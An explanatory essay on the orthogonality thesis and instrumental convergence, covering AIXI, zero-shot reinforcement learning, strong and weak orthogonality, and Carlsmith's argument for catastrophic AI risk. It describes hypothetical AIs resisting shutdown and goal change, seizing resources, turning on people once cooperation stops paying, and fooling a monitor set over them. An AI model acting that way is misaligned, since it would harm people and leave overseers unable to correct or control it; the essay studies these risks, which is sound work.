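# Which goals a capable AI must be able to pursue for the AI risk argument to work

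## The orthogonality thesis and the doubt about efficient agents

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and motivation can vary independently in possible minds, especially artificial ones, so knowing how capable an agent is gives very little information about what it wants. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) put it forward as one of two premises in an argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. He wrote that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. If someone takes a job for the salary and wants the salary to buy a house, the job and the salary are instrumental goals, and the house is a final goal if she wants it for itself.

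Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which doesn't include good judgment about what to want. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. The man therefore prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest ache on another day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still forecast and plan flawlessly, and those abilities let a system change the world. He treats morality the same way. There may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent who understood them, but a superb planner might lack the ability to understand them.

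The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a slightly narrower thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so unwieldy that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. The thesis is also about what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a goal of one's choosing would be easy in practice.

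### From strange goals to dangerous ones

The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Bostrom mentions it alongside machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate digits of pi forever. He thinks goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

None of these goals involves hostility to people. The danger comes from Bostrom's second premise, instrumental convergence, which holds that many different final goals tend to favour the same means. An agent can usually do more for its goal if nobody switches it off, and if its goal stays the same, its future self will keep serving that goal. Better technology and more matter and energy also help, whether the agent is making paperclips or calculating pi. A pi-calculating machine would therefore often have reason to take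 resources that people need and to remove anyone able to stop it. It might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yielded more digits, then turn on them when it did not. A modest target would not obviously remove the danger. An agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32, provided that no other action scored higher.

Researchers disagree about how much this premise predicts. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalized the idea in decision theory and found "at least an element of truth" in it, but also found that one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing something about its final goals. The premise predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the ones that worry people most.

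Instrumental convergence would matter much less if capable machines could not have such goals. The orthogonality thesis is meant to answer the objection that anything clever enough to overpower humanity would also be clever enough to see that paperclips are pointless. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) draw the practical lesson that good goals will not appear by themselves as a system gets smarter, and that when two agents of very different intelligence want incompatible things, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. The objection still has defenders. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values.

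### A planner with a slot for the objective

The most direct reason to accept the thesis is that one can write down a design in which the goal is a replaceable part. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), an essay on how learning systems work, says this is how people usually pictured general AI before deep learning, as an agent with three components.

The first is a world model. Given a policy $\pi$, meaning a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might meet, the model assigns a probability to every history $h$ that could follow. The second is an objective $U$, which gives each history a score. The third is a planner. For each policy it averages the scores, weighting them by the model's probabilities, and it returns the policy with the highest average:

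$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, U(h)$$

Here "arg max" means the policy that maximizes the expression after it. We can call the whole a planner-plus-objective agent.

Suppose such an agent controls a workshop overnight. The workshop has one paperclip press, rather dry, and the world model's predictions are these:

| Policy | Predicted outcome | Expected paperclips | Expected electricity |
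|---|---|---|---|
| Run the press at once | Even odds of 1,000 clips using 40 kWh, or a jam with no clips using 10 kWh | 500 | 25 kWh |
| Oil the press, then run it | 900 clips using 40 kWh | 900 | 40 kWh |
| Leave everything off | No clips, no electricity | 0 | 0 kWh |

If $U$ is the number of paperclips, the planner returns the second policy. If $U$ is instead minus the electricity used, the same planner with the same predictions returns the third policy, which leaves the workshop dark. The paperclip objective does not include oil. The agent oils the press because the search found that oiling is a step towards making paperclips, and an instrumental goal in this design is only a step of this kind.

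Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article setting out the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reduces the planner's work to two factual questions: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. A person promised a fortune by rich aliens for each paperclip would face the same questions and find nothing odd about them. Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that an agent could want paperclips for their own sake, from a strong form, that such an agent can be as straightforward as the person paid to make them. Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true for agents with a separate utility function, since a programmer can replace that function with another. He adds that many designs, including neural networks and human beings, have no separate utility function to replace.

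### AIXI and the price of generality

The workshop agent was given its world model and had only three policies to compare. AIXI, a mathematical construction, has neither advantage. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents it as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for it, so simpler environments count for more. As observations come in, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the environments by weight.

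In this original form AIXI maximizes only one kind of thing, a reward signal that arrives with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the reward total with a utility function $u$ over entire histories of actions and observations:

$$\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\xi,\pi}[u]$$

Here $\xi$ is the weighted mixture of environments. The formula is the earlier one with a universal world model filled in. Wyeth and Hutter showed that a best policy exists whenever $u$ is continuous. Continuity means roughly that events in the very distant future cannot change the score much.

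They also give a case where the condition fails. An agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ scores $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more step always scores slightly higher, but never pressing the button scores nothing, so no policy is best. This is a mild exception to "any objective will do", because an agent that settled for pressing at step 1,000 would still score 0.999 out of a possible 1. A more awkward restriction is that $u$ scores what the agent does and observes, so paperclips count only to the extent that they show up in its observations. Yudkowsky concedes something similar in his article about AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, saying that it would not be easy to make it care about diamonds in the world rather than its own sensory data. He answers that the thesis requires only that at least one suitable agent exist somewhere in the space of designs, not that every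 architecture suit every goal.

AIXI's generality makes it uncomputable, so no machine could run it exactly. AIXItl does at least as well as any agent limited to programs of length $l$ and running time $t$, but its own computation time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 1,000 bits, which would fit in one text message, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{301}$, compared with something like $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

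Two decades of work have not produced a practical version of AIXI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, that brute-force approximations to AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence, and that the more realistic variants remain impractical. They do see a similarity to present systems, in that training a huge model to predict text is a little like building AIXI's predictor, and adding explicit search and planning would follow the rest of AIXI's design. They regard it as an open question how far today's AI agents fit that description.

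So AIXI shows that great competence is compatible with an arbitrary objective, but it settles nothing about machines with limited resources. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this objection in the comments on the Arbital article. He wrote that the only robust argument he could see for the thesis was that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal, and that this "doesn't speak to efficiency". The objection has some force because Armstrong himself describes intelligence as the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources.

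### The realizability challenge

The realizability challenge is an objection based on this gap. It holds that even if a planner can accept any objective in theory, it may not be possible to build an efficient agent for every objective. The formula is defined by the best of all policies, and no real machine can check them all. With ten options at each of a hundred steps, there are already $10^{100}$ sequences of actions. A real agent has to ignore nearly all of these, and which ones it can safely ignore depends on its goal. A chess program that discards any move losing its queen for nothing will search quickly and well if its goal is to win, but if its goal is to lose, the same rule discards its best moves.

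*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes practical general AI as AIXI with the brute-force search replaced by heuristics that work especially well for a particular agent's rewards and environments. If that is right, replacing $U$ in a working agent could make it much less competent. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another.

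Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has made the difficulty precise. Its "zero-shot" methods try to prepare an agent for rewards that nobody has specified yet. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) describes a method in which an agent explores without any reward and stores what it learns in two functions. Roughly, $F$ captures where each action leads in the long run, and $B$ captures how the agent can reach each situation. Once a reward $r$ is specified, the method multiplies it by $B$ and averages over the data to get a list of $d$ numbers. $F$ then yields a policy from those numbers without any planning.

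This agent also takes its objective as an input, but the input is only a list of $d$ numbers. Any part of the reward uncorrelated with $B$ is treated as zero. Two rewards that reduce to the same list produce the same behaviour, however different they were, and *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) even says that the full point of zero-shot learning is to decide "which rewards to lump together under the same policy".

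Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that an exact representation needs the slot's width, $d$, to be at least the number of state–action pairs. A ten-by-ten grid with four moves per square needs 400 numbers, and a continuous world, like the one a robot moves in, needs infinitely many. For any smaller $d$, the method's estimate of the best achievable value is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards, and a more expressive neural network does not remove the error.

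That is a real but limited instance of the challenge. The theorem guarantees poor performance on some rewards but doesn't identify which. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, on the unseen tasks researchers have tried, policies from this method performed about 80% as well as those from leading methods trained to convergence on each task. The theorem also concerns a single representation that must serve all rewards. The orthogonality thesis requires less, because each goal can have its own agent, with shortcuts shaped to that goal from the start. A chess program designed to lose, for example, could have good rules of thumb for losing. Touati and Ollivier themselves suggest steps toward this kind of tailoring, such as building in the variables that are likely to matter or fine-tuning once the reward is known.

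The remaining claim is that some objectives have no efficient agent, even with shortcuts designed for them. No one can test this by swapping rewards in an existing system. Yudkowsky's article argues that a critic who says this about paperclips must hold that engineers could make the unbounded design efficient when its objective is to protect all sapient life, but never when its objective is to maximize the number of paperclips. That is hard to believe. It is much easier to believe that some objective, among the endless variety the formula accepts, has no efficient agent.

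Whether such exceptions would damage the case for AI risk depends on which of two premises the case requires. The first is that every achievable objective has an efficient agent that could pursue it, which is false if there is a single exception. The second is that at least some misaligned goals have efficient agents that could pursue them, where misaligned goals are final goals whose competent pursuit would conflict seriously with human interests. This second premise is false only if every misaligned goal is an exception.

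## The strong version: any achievable goal at no extra cost

People have used the name "orthogonality thesis" for both of these premises and for several other claims. The claims differ in which goals they cover and in how capable an agent with each goal can be. A goal is tractable if it is computationally feasible to find actions that achieve it, as it is for making paperclips. The list below runs roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

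| Claim | Goals it covers | What is possible for them |
|---|---|---|
| Some-goals claim | At least some tractable, misaligned goals | A highly capable agent for each |
| Most-goals claim | Most tractable goals | A highly capable agent for each |
| Weak orthogonality | Every tractable goal | Some agent for each, perhaps an awkward or inefficient one |
| Strong orthogonality | Every tractable goal | An agent for each that faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal |
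| Literal claim | Every goal whatever | A highly capable agent for each |

Strong orthogonality implies weak orthogonality, because the weak version requires only that such agents be possible, whether or not they face extra difficulty. If highly capable agents are possible, strong orthogonality also implies the most-goals claim. The some-goals claim then follows unless every misaligned goal is an exception to the most-goals claim. The literal claim implies everything in the table except strong orthogonality, because it allows that an agent with a strange goal might face extra difficulty.

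Weak orthogonality is less useful than its place in the table suggests, because it covers every tractable goal but lets the agents be arbitrarily inefficient. A paperclip maximizer that needed a Moon-sized computer to run a small shop would satisfy it but wouldn't be a threat. So weak orthogonality doesn't imply even the some-goals claim without an added limit on how inefficient the agents may be.

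In all five claims the agent may differ from goal to goal. *Orthogonality is expensive* calls this orthogonality in design and contrasts it with orthogonality at runtime, where a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Runtime orthogonality is much more demanding, since it replaces "for every goal there is an agent that can pursue it" ($\forall U\, \exists A$) with "there is one agent that can pursue every goal" ($\exists A\, \forall U$).

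### Goals that no capable agent could pursue

The literal claim is false. Yudkowsky's Arbital article gives two goals that would defeat any agent. One is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digitized record of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 turns any data into a string of 512 bits, and nobody knows a better way to get a chosen string than trial and error. A given state of the universe has about a one in $10^{154}$ chance of producing zero. The other goal is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which is a contradiction. Yudkowsky's test in both cases is whether we could do it if aliens offered us a fortune, and we could not.

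An agent could still have such a goal. Armstrong points out that disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", is a perfectly good goal for an intelligent system. The system would soon see that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. An agent with the hash goal might likewise be excellent at prediction and planning and never succeed. If the literal claim required only that a highly intelligent agent could *want* anything, these examples would not refute it.

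Armstrong gives counterexamples himself. An agent that wants to impress people who wish it were less efficient has the same problem as Bostrom's system that wanted to be stupid, though indirectly, through what other people want. He also imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it might become. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. This agent wants to prove the statement that its improved self could not, so every gain in intelligence puts the goal out of reach. Yudkowsky excludes a related group of goals, those that dictate how an agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

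Armstrong sets aside unwieldy goals and goals like his own examples, then defends the restricted thesis for agents that could exist in theory. For agents that people could build, he aims only to show that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals, and he thinks this keeps nearly all the practical implications. This second claim is close to the most-goals claim and just as vague, because there are infinitely many goals and "most" has no exact meaning without a chosen way to count them.

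Proponents of the thesis already exclude circular preferences, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A sceptical commenter on the Arbital article asked where the exclusions would stop, because a better understanding of intelligence might rule out more goals. If "goal" comes to mean whatever a powerful agent can have, the thesis becomes a tautology. A defender replied that every argument he knew of that uses the thesis still works without circular preferences, since a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer should both still be possible. That is a fair reply, but the argument then depends on two particular goals being possible, rather than every goal.

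### What "no extra cost" means

Strong orthogonality is a claim about cost, and we can write it as an inequality. Let $S(U)$ be the cost of the search for actions that score well on a goal $U$. Let $C(U)$ be the cost of the cheapest agent that gets equally good results because it wants $U$ for its own sake. Then strong orthogonality holds that

$$C(U) \le S(U) + c \quad \text{for every tractable } U$$

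where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $U$.

Suppose that finding a good plan takes 1,000 units of computation for making paperclips and 5,000 for running a hospital, and that $c$ is 50. The two agents may then use up to 1,050 and 5,050 units, respectively. The hospital agent uses almost five times as much, but this is consistent with strong orthogonality because running a hospital is a harder problem. Strong orthogonality would be violated if the paperclip agent needed 1,300 units, for instance because it had to use another 250 to keep itself from noticing that paperclips are pointless.

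In the comments on his article, Yudkowsky suggested a looser standard, that a paperclip maximizer need only be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. The inequality is stricter, and closer to what Christiano had assumed the thesis meant. With a fixed overhead of 50 units, the paperclip agent is about 95% efficient when the search takes 1,000 units and 99.995% efficient when it takes a million. If its goal instead made every search take 5% more units, its efficiency would stay at about 95% however large the search, which meets the looser standard but not the inequality.

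Yudkowsky includes only the outward search in $S(U)$, which is the problem of finding external actions that achieve the external goal. He leaves out two inward problems: how the agent can ensure that it keeps pursuing $U$, and what kind of successor would want to pursue $U$. If these were especially hard for every goal except being nice to all sapient life, he would accept that as evidence against the thesis.

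If the inward problems counted as part of $S(U)$, no such evidence could refute the thesis. Any difficulty a paperclip maximizer had in keeping its goal would count as part of the difficulty of making paperclips, so both sides of the inequality would rise together. Yudkowsky wants the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice", so he describes what would refute it. The thesis would be false if a paperclip maximizer could stay devoted to paperclips only through some defect in its ability to reflect on itself, and that defect also made it less intelligent. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not have the defect and could outperform it.

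Cost can also mean the length of an agent's code. In this sense, strong orthogonality implies that the shortest program for an agent with a given level of intelligence and a given goal is about as long as the code for the intelligence plus the code for the goal, plus a constant. A complicated goal makes the program longer, but only by as much as it takes to write the goal down. The equation would not hold if some goals needed extra code to work with a powerful planner, or if some needed almost no additional code because the planner already contained the concepts they use.

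Code length affects how natural a combination of intelligence and goal is, because a search through possible programs is more likely to find short ones. But it is a poor guide to how well the agent would perform. The hash goal takes a few lines to write, yet no feasible search achieves it. A full statement of what people value might fill many volumes, but an agent of modest ability could start acting on parts of it today.

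### Which arguments bear on cost

Yudkowsky lists several arguments for the thesis, roughly in order of strength, and considers the objection that they prove too much, because the same reasoning might also show that a highly intelligent mind could believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Considering this objection is a good way to separate arguments that an agent exists from arguments that it would be efficient.

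The size of the space of possible minds is weak support for the strong version. If minds are programs a million bits long, there are $2^{1,000,000}$ of them, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. But this applies equally to the claim that some mind believes 2 + 2 = 5, and such a mind might be feeble in other ways. Yudkowsky grants that, for anyone not already convinced, the argument supports only an "ultraweak" thesis. The sceptical commenter compared it to claiming that some whole number must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many whole numbers.

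Yudkowsky has a stronger argument, based on the philosopher David Hume's distinction between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be. An agent can predict how many paperclips a policy would produce without deciding whether paperclips are worth having. A preference for paperclips need not spoil the agent's predictions about steel, electricity and money the way a false belief about arithmetic would. This is some evidence that the preference doesn't make the agent less efficient, but it is incomplete. As Yudkowsky notes, an efficient agent also has to choose which experiments to run and which questions to spend computing power on, which requires some ranking of what matters.

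Yudkowsky's main example for the strong form is an alien who pays people a galaxy's worth of resources for each paperclip they make. People would still remember to harvest food, and they would keep working out which other activities would increase the number of paperclips. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as we, or a superintelligent version of us, would be for pay.

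The story shows that $S(U)$ is manageable for paperclips. It is weaker evidence about $C(U)$, because the workers in the story are people with human curiosity and habits, who want the payment for human reasons. Someone who suspects that competence depends on such motives can accept the story about the alien and still doubt that a desire for paperclips could replace them.

A construction by Armstrong partly fills this gap. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun does not change how intelligent they are. Armstrong builds a similar threat into a program. It combines a human-level AI, whose overriding goal is its own survival, with a simple monitor that measures progress towards some goal $G$ and punishes or erases the AI if there isn't enough. The combined system works towards any $G$ for which the monitor can measure progress. In a milder version, the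 monitor rewards the AI through an internal channel, as an employer pays wages.

This is a good argument for weak orthogonality, which allows for agents as awkward as this one. The system has to run the monitor, and its more intelligent part has a reason to fool the monitor whenever that is easier than working for $G$. Armstrong expects that a human-like AI would quickly adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors, and that the monitor could then be removed. If that happened reliably for every goal, most of the inefficiency would disappear, but the construction doesn't ensure that it would.

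### Curiosity and staying the same

One objection to the strong version is that an agent that cared only about paperclips would lack curiosity, so it might ignore electromagnetism and lose to an agent that enjoyed science. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who makes this objection is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a competent paperclip maximizer will know this as well as we do and will study it. More generally, he thinks it is not vastly harder to do something as a means to an end, such as getting milk from the refrigerator in order to drink it, than to do it for its own sake.

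This argument does concern efficiency, and no similar argument can be made for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Most of the thinking in a large project is about subproblems far removed from the final goal. An agent that needs titanium for a space probe may have to decide where to lay the next stretch of track for its ore carts, and the best answer is nearly the same whether the probe will eventually help make paperclips or art. Checking now and then that the track does not interfere with the final goal adds little work.

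The argument works less well for benefits that nobody can foresee. Some research turns out to be useful in ways no one could have predicted, and an agent that loves puzzles will do it without estimating its benefits. A paperclip maximizer would need a policy of spending some time on whatever looked interesting, much as governments fund basic research without knowing what will come of it. It would also need a sense of what is interesting. It could probably learn both from the history of science, so any remaining handicap might be small, but the strict form of strong orthogonality rules out even a small handicap that grows with the task.

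Yudkowsky left the inward problem of keeping a goal out of $S(U)$, so he needs a separate reason to think it is easy. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that taking it would lead to murders, which would be bad by his present values. A paperclip maximizer would refuse to become a humanitarian for the same reason. The sceptical commenter replied that this shows that agents will try to preserve their preferences, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences might also want to keep them, and they could limit how powerful it became.

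An agent might also choose to change its goals. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose potential partners can inspect its goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that they would trust it enough to make a deal. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if that part was so unlikely to matter that the storage was better used for something else. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020) develops the point about deals into an objection to strong orthogonality. An AI could gain by changing its goals in ways that made it better at bargaining, threatening and resisting blackmail, and its intelligence would influence which changes it made. In very competitive environments, AIs might end up with nearly the same goals.

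If that is right, an agent that kept its original goal would be at a disadvantage, and the disadvantage would probably be greater for agents whose goals were further from the favoured ones. The inequality does not allow for such a disadvantage. But the pressure depends on other agents being able to observe the goals and being strong enough to matter, so an AI without serious rivals would have much less reason to change its goal.

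Researchers have also tried to describe agents that provably keep their goals when they modify themselves, and their designs don't require any particular goal. According to the Arbital article, the most recent of these designs as of early 2017 needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. For a size of ten, that is on the order of $2^{2^{10}}$ steps, or about $10^{308}$. These designs make it hard to argue that self-reflection must lead to one particular goal. Like AIXI, however, they are weak evidence about efficient agents because they need an impractical amount of computation.

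### An unlimited designer

Armstrong tries to get from unlimited agents to limited ones by having an unlimited agent design a limited one. In his thought experiment, something like AIXI, with impossible resources and a goal $G$, is asked to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish $G$. It would produce the most effective limited agent for that purpose. The designer could not exist, but the AI it designed still could, because whether a machine is physically possible does not depend on how its design was found.

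Armstrong then lists what someone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to accept. There must be some goal $G$ for which no efficient real-world algorithm can exist. The unlimited designer could not produce one, and neither could a highly motivated human society with a million years, huge resources and extensive knowledge of AI. No pattern of reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce one either. Because Armstrong treats a society as an algorithm too, a rich human society that badly wanted to achieve $G$ must be unable to do so, as must any alien society. He calls these extraordinarily strong claims and thinks the one about a motivated human society contradicts everything we know about human nature.

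These claims are extraordinary when the goal is making paperclips. But Armstrong says that the later ones all derive from the first, so they show how much the denial involves without giving independent evidence against it. The thought experiment has the same limitation, because the designer finds the best limited agent for $G$, and that agent may still be bad at achieving it. The agent also need not want $G$, since a designer interested only in results might choose an AI that wanted something else and worked for $G$ under a monitor, if that were most efficient.

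The denier also needs to defend the list for just one goal. A rich and motivated society would indeed fail with the hash goal. Armstrong's exclusions do not remove that goal, because it is short and does not mention intelligence. So the restricted thesis needs Yudkowsky's condition of tractability if it is to cover achieving goals as well as having them.

Armstrong's argument about oracles comes closer to showing that changing an AI's goal takes little extra work. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including the likely consequences of decisions. If a human-level AI with goal $G$ asked an oracle what each of its options would lead to, and picked the one that best served $G$, the two together would form a superintelligent agent with goal $G$. Anyone who denies this has to hold that nobody could build an oracle, or that its predictions would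 somehow become useless to an agent with the wrong goal.

The oracle requires far more resources than the rest of the system, and it can be the same for every goal, which is roughly what the inequality requires. The difficulty is in choosing the questions. A human-level AI can ask only about plans it has thought of. If the system needs a more powerful planner to come up with better ones, the realizability challenge applies to that planner.

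Armstrong is also more cautious about "every goal" than the list might suggest. He argues separately against convergence, the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers who suspected this would try everything they could to prevent it, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts. He concedes that the argument is weaker against what he calls incompleteness, the view that no superintelligence we design could have goals from certain large categories. Incompleteness, if true, would be enough to contradict orthogonality.

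### What the strong version adds

Yudkowsky draws two conclusions relevant to policy from the orthogonality thesis. The first is that it is possible to build a nice AI. The second is that people can try to build one and fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice anyway.

The warning about failure requires only that a capable agent could have some harmful goals. The hopeful proposition requires that it could have one particular goal, niceness, which might be an exception even if most goals are possible. Weak orthogonality rules this out if niceness is tractable. Yudkowsky again tests this with an offer of money: an AI could be nice to the extent that someone offered a billion dollars could tell you how to be nice, and that what they told you to do was physically achievable.

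If strong orthogonality is true, a nice AI need not be any less competent than a harmful one, since neither is handicapped by its goal. That would matter a great deal if the two competed. A failure of the thesis would not necessarily be reassuring, because the goals that do handicap an AI might be the nice ones. Christiano, who doubts the strong form, thinks human values are a much likelier exception than paperclips. Even if the two AIs were equally competent, an AI that has to protect people while it builds a factory would have a harder task than a paperclip maximizer, because it must reject some plans that the maximizer could use. Strong orthogonality allows for this difference, which is part of $S(U)$.

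Both propositions also depend on what developers can do with the methods they have. The Arbital article names two further assumptions about these methods. "Implementation dependence" means that the methods available to human developers are varied enough to produce both AIs that share our values and AIs that do not. "Value loadability" means that at least one feasible method lets developers choose the goal.

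*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people overstate the chance of hostile AI because they move from the possibility of strange goals to the expectation that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated. Strong orthogonality would not justify that expectation even if it were true. Every tractable goal could be equally easy to give to an AI, and the methods developers used could still nearly always produce good goals.

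## The weaker version: some dangerous goals are enough

The best-known argument that AI could end in catastrophe has six premises, and orthogonality does not appear in any of them. Carlsmith (2021) set out the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and Thorstad (2026) restates it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* to criticize it. The premises are that (1) by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents at an acceptable price; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control altogether; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

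The argument still depends on a claim about goals, because nobody could deploy a powerful misaligned agent if every powerful agent had to have harmless goals. To find out how strong that claim must be, it helps to start with a more modest conclusion, that a catastrophe could happen:

1. People could build an AI agent capable of taking control from humanity if its goal called for that.
2. An agent that capable could effectively pursue any achievable final goal.
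3. At least one achievable goal is misaligned, could result from methods that developers might use, and would give the agent more reason to take control than to do anything else.
4. An agent that took control for the sake of such a goal would cause a catastrophe.
5. Therefore, a catastrophe is possible.

Premise 2 is about every achievable goal, but the argument uses it only for the one goal that premise 3 describes. We can therefore put the some-goals claim in its place:

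- 2*. An agent that capable could effectively pursue at least some achievable, misaligned goals.
- 3*. At least one of those goals could result from methods that developers might use, and would give the agent more reason to take control than to do anything else.

The conclusion follows as before. The words "of those goals" in premise 3* are essential, because a single goal has to do all the work. Suppose that a capable agent could pursue paperclips but no training method would ever produce that goal, and that training could produce a wish to deliver milk but nobody needs to conquer the world to deliver milk. Each part of the argument would then be true of some goal, and there would still be no danger. Write $P(G)$ for "a highly capable agent could pursue $G$", $R(G)$ for "real methods could produce an agent with $G$", and $T(G)$ for "taking control is the best way to serve $G$". The argument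 requires

$$\exists G\,[P(G) \wedge R(G) \wedge T(G)]$$

where $G$ is misaligned, and this is more than the three separate claims that some goal satisfies $P$, some goal satisfies $R$ and some goal satisfies $T$.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that one could perhaps accept that a superintelligence might have bad goals without accepting the whole orthogonality thesis. He defends the thesis anyway, since it entails the weaker claim. But a counterexample like the hash goal refutes the literal thesis without refuting the weaker claim, which is the one that matters. Dung also relaxes premise 1, since an AI might be able to overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by being better at a few strategically important things.

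### Missing goals and shared goals

Armstrong's two ways of denying the orthogonality thesis affect the AI risk argument very differently. One of them, incompleteness, rules out only certain categories of goals. If no superintelligence could want to calculate pi forever or count grains of sand, but one could want to maximize paperclips, the thesis would be false but the danger would remain.

Convergence leaves only a small set of goals, by which Armstrong means a set smaller than the range of present human motivations. Those goals could still be dangerous: if every superintelligence came to seek as much energy as possible, catastrophe would be close to certain. The argument fails only if all the goals open to a highly capable AI are harmless, however many there are.

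Armstrong's point that designers would resist convergence works well against this harmless kind of convergence. For it to happen, every designer who wanted an AI that harmed people would have to fail, even one who programmed it not to care about morality. Any self-improving AI that tried to keep a harmful goal would have to fail too. Armstrong also asks why goals that escape their designers' control should end up in a narrower range than the designers intended. One might just as well expect accidents and faulty programming to spread them over a wider range.

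If people could copy a particular human mind into a computer, they would also have a more direct way to build an AI with a harmful goal. They could give it any goal that a human has ever had, and Armstrong's survey of human motives includes those of serial killers as well as saints. So someone who thinks that general intelligence requires a human-like mind still has to explain why that mind could not be dangerous. The philosophers Müller and Cannon, whom Dung answers, suggest that the ability to reconsider one's goals may come with general intelligence. These considerations make it hard to believe that harmful goals are impossible. They are much weaker evidence about how often AIs will have such goals, since few developers will be trying to build an AI that harms people.

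### Five conditions on a dangerous goal

For a single goal to support the whole argument, it should be tractable, misaligned, open-ended and stable, and real training should be able to produce it. A goal is open-ended if an AI could always achieve it more fully with more resources and time.

Misalignment comes in degrees. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea. This goal is undesirable, but we shouldn't expect the system to overthrow governments to achieve it. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough for the risk argument. An agent might consider humanity's loss of control far less bad than it is, or it might value something else so highly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that loss.

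Suppose an agent assigns –1,000 points to humanity's loss of control and +1 point to every million paperclips. It would accept the loss for any plan that yielded more than a billion extra paperclips. If paperclips could add at most 500 points in total, no number of them would be enough. Whether a goal is open-ended therefore matters a great deal, even for an agent that also cares about people.

Goal stability matters because taking control might take a long time. Bostrom expects most agents to protect their goals, but there are exceptions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right button changes it back. The agent therefore best achieves its goal by doing something that changes that goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental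 Convergence* (2025) goes further and argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. If that is right, we cannot infer stability from intelligence. But a goal can also last because nothing happens to change it, and for a plan that takes a month, it only has to last a month.

The table compares five goals on four of the five conditions. It leaves out stability because that depends more on the agent than on what the goal is.

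| Final goal | Tractable | Misaligned | Open-ended | Could training produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible | Yes | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Make the hash of the universe's state equal zero as often as possible | No | Yes, if the agent keeps trying | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Maximize the number of paperclips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, but few would aim for it |
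| Cure cancer as fast as possible, whatever the cost | Probably | Yes | Partly | Perhaps, from a badly chosen reward |
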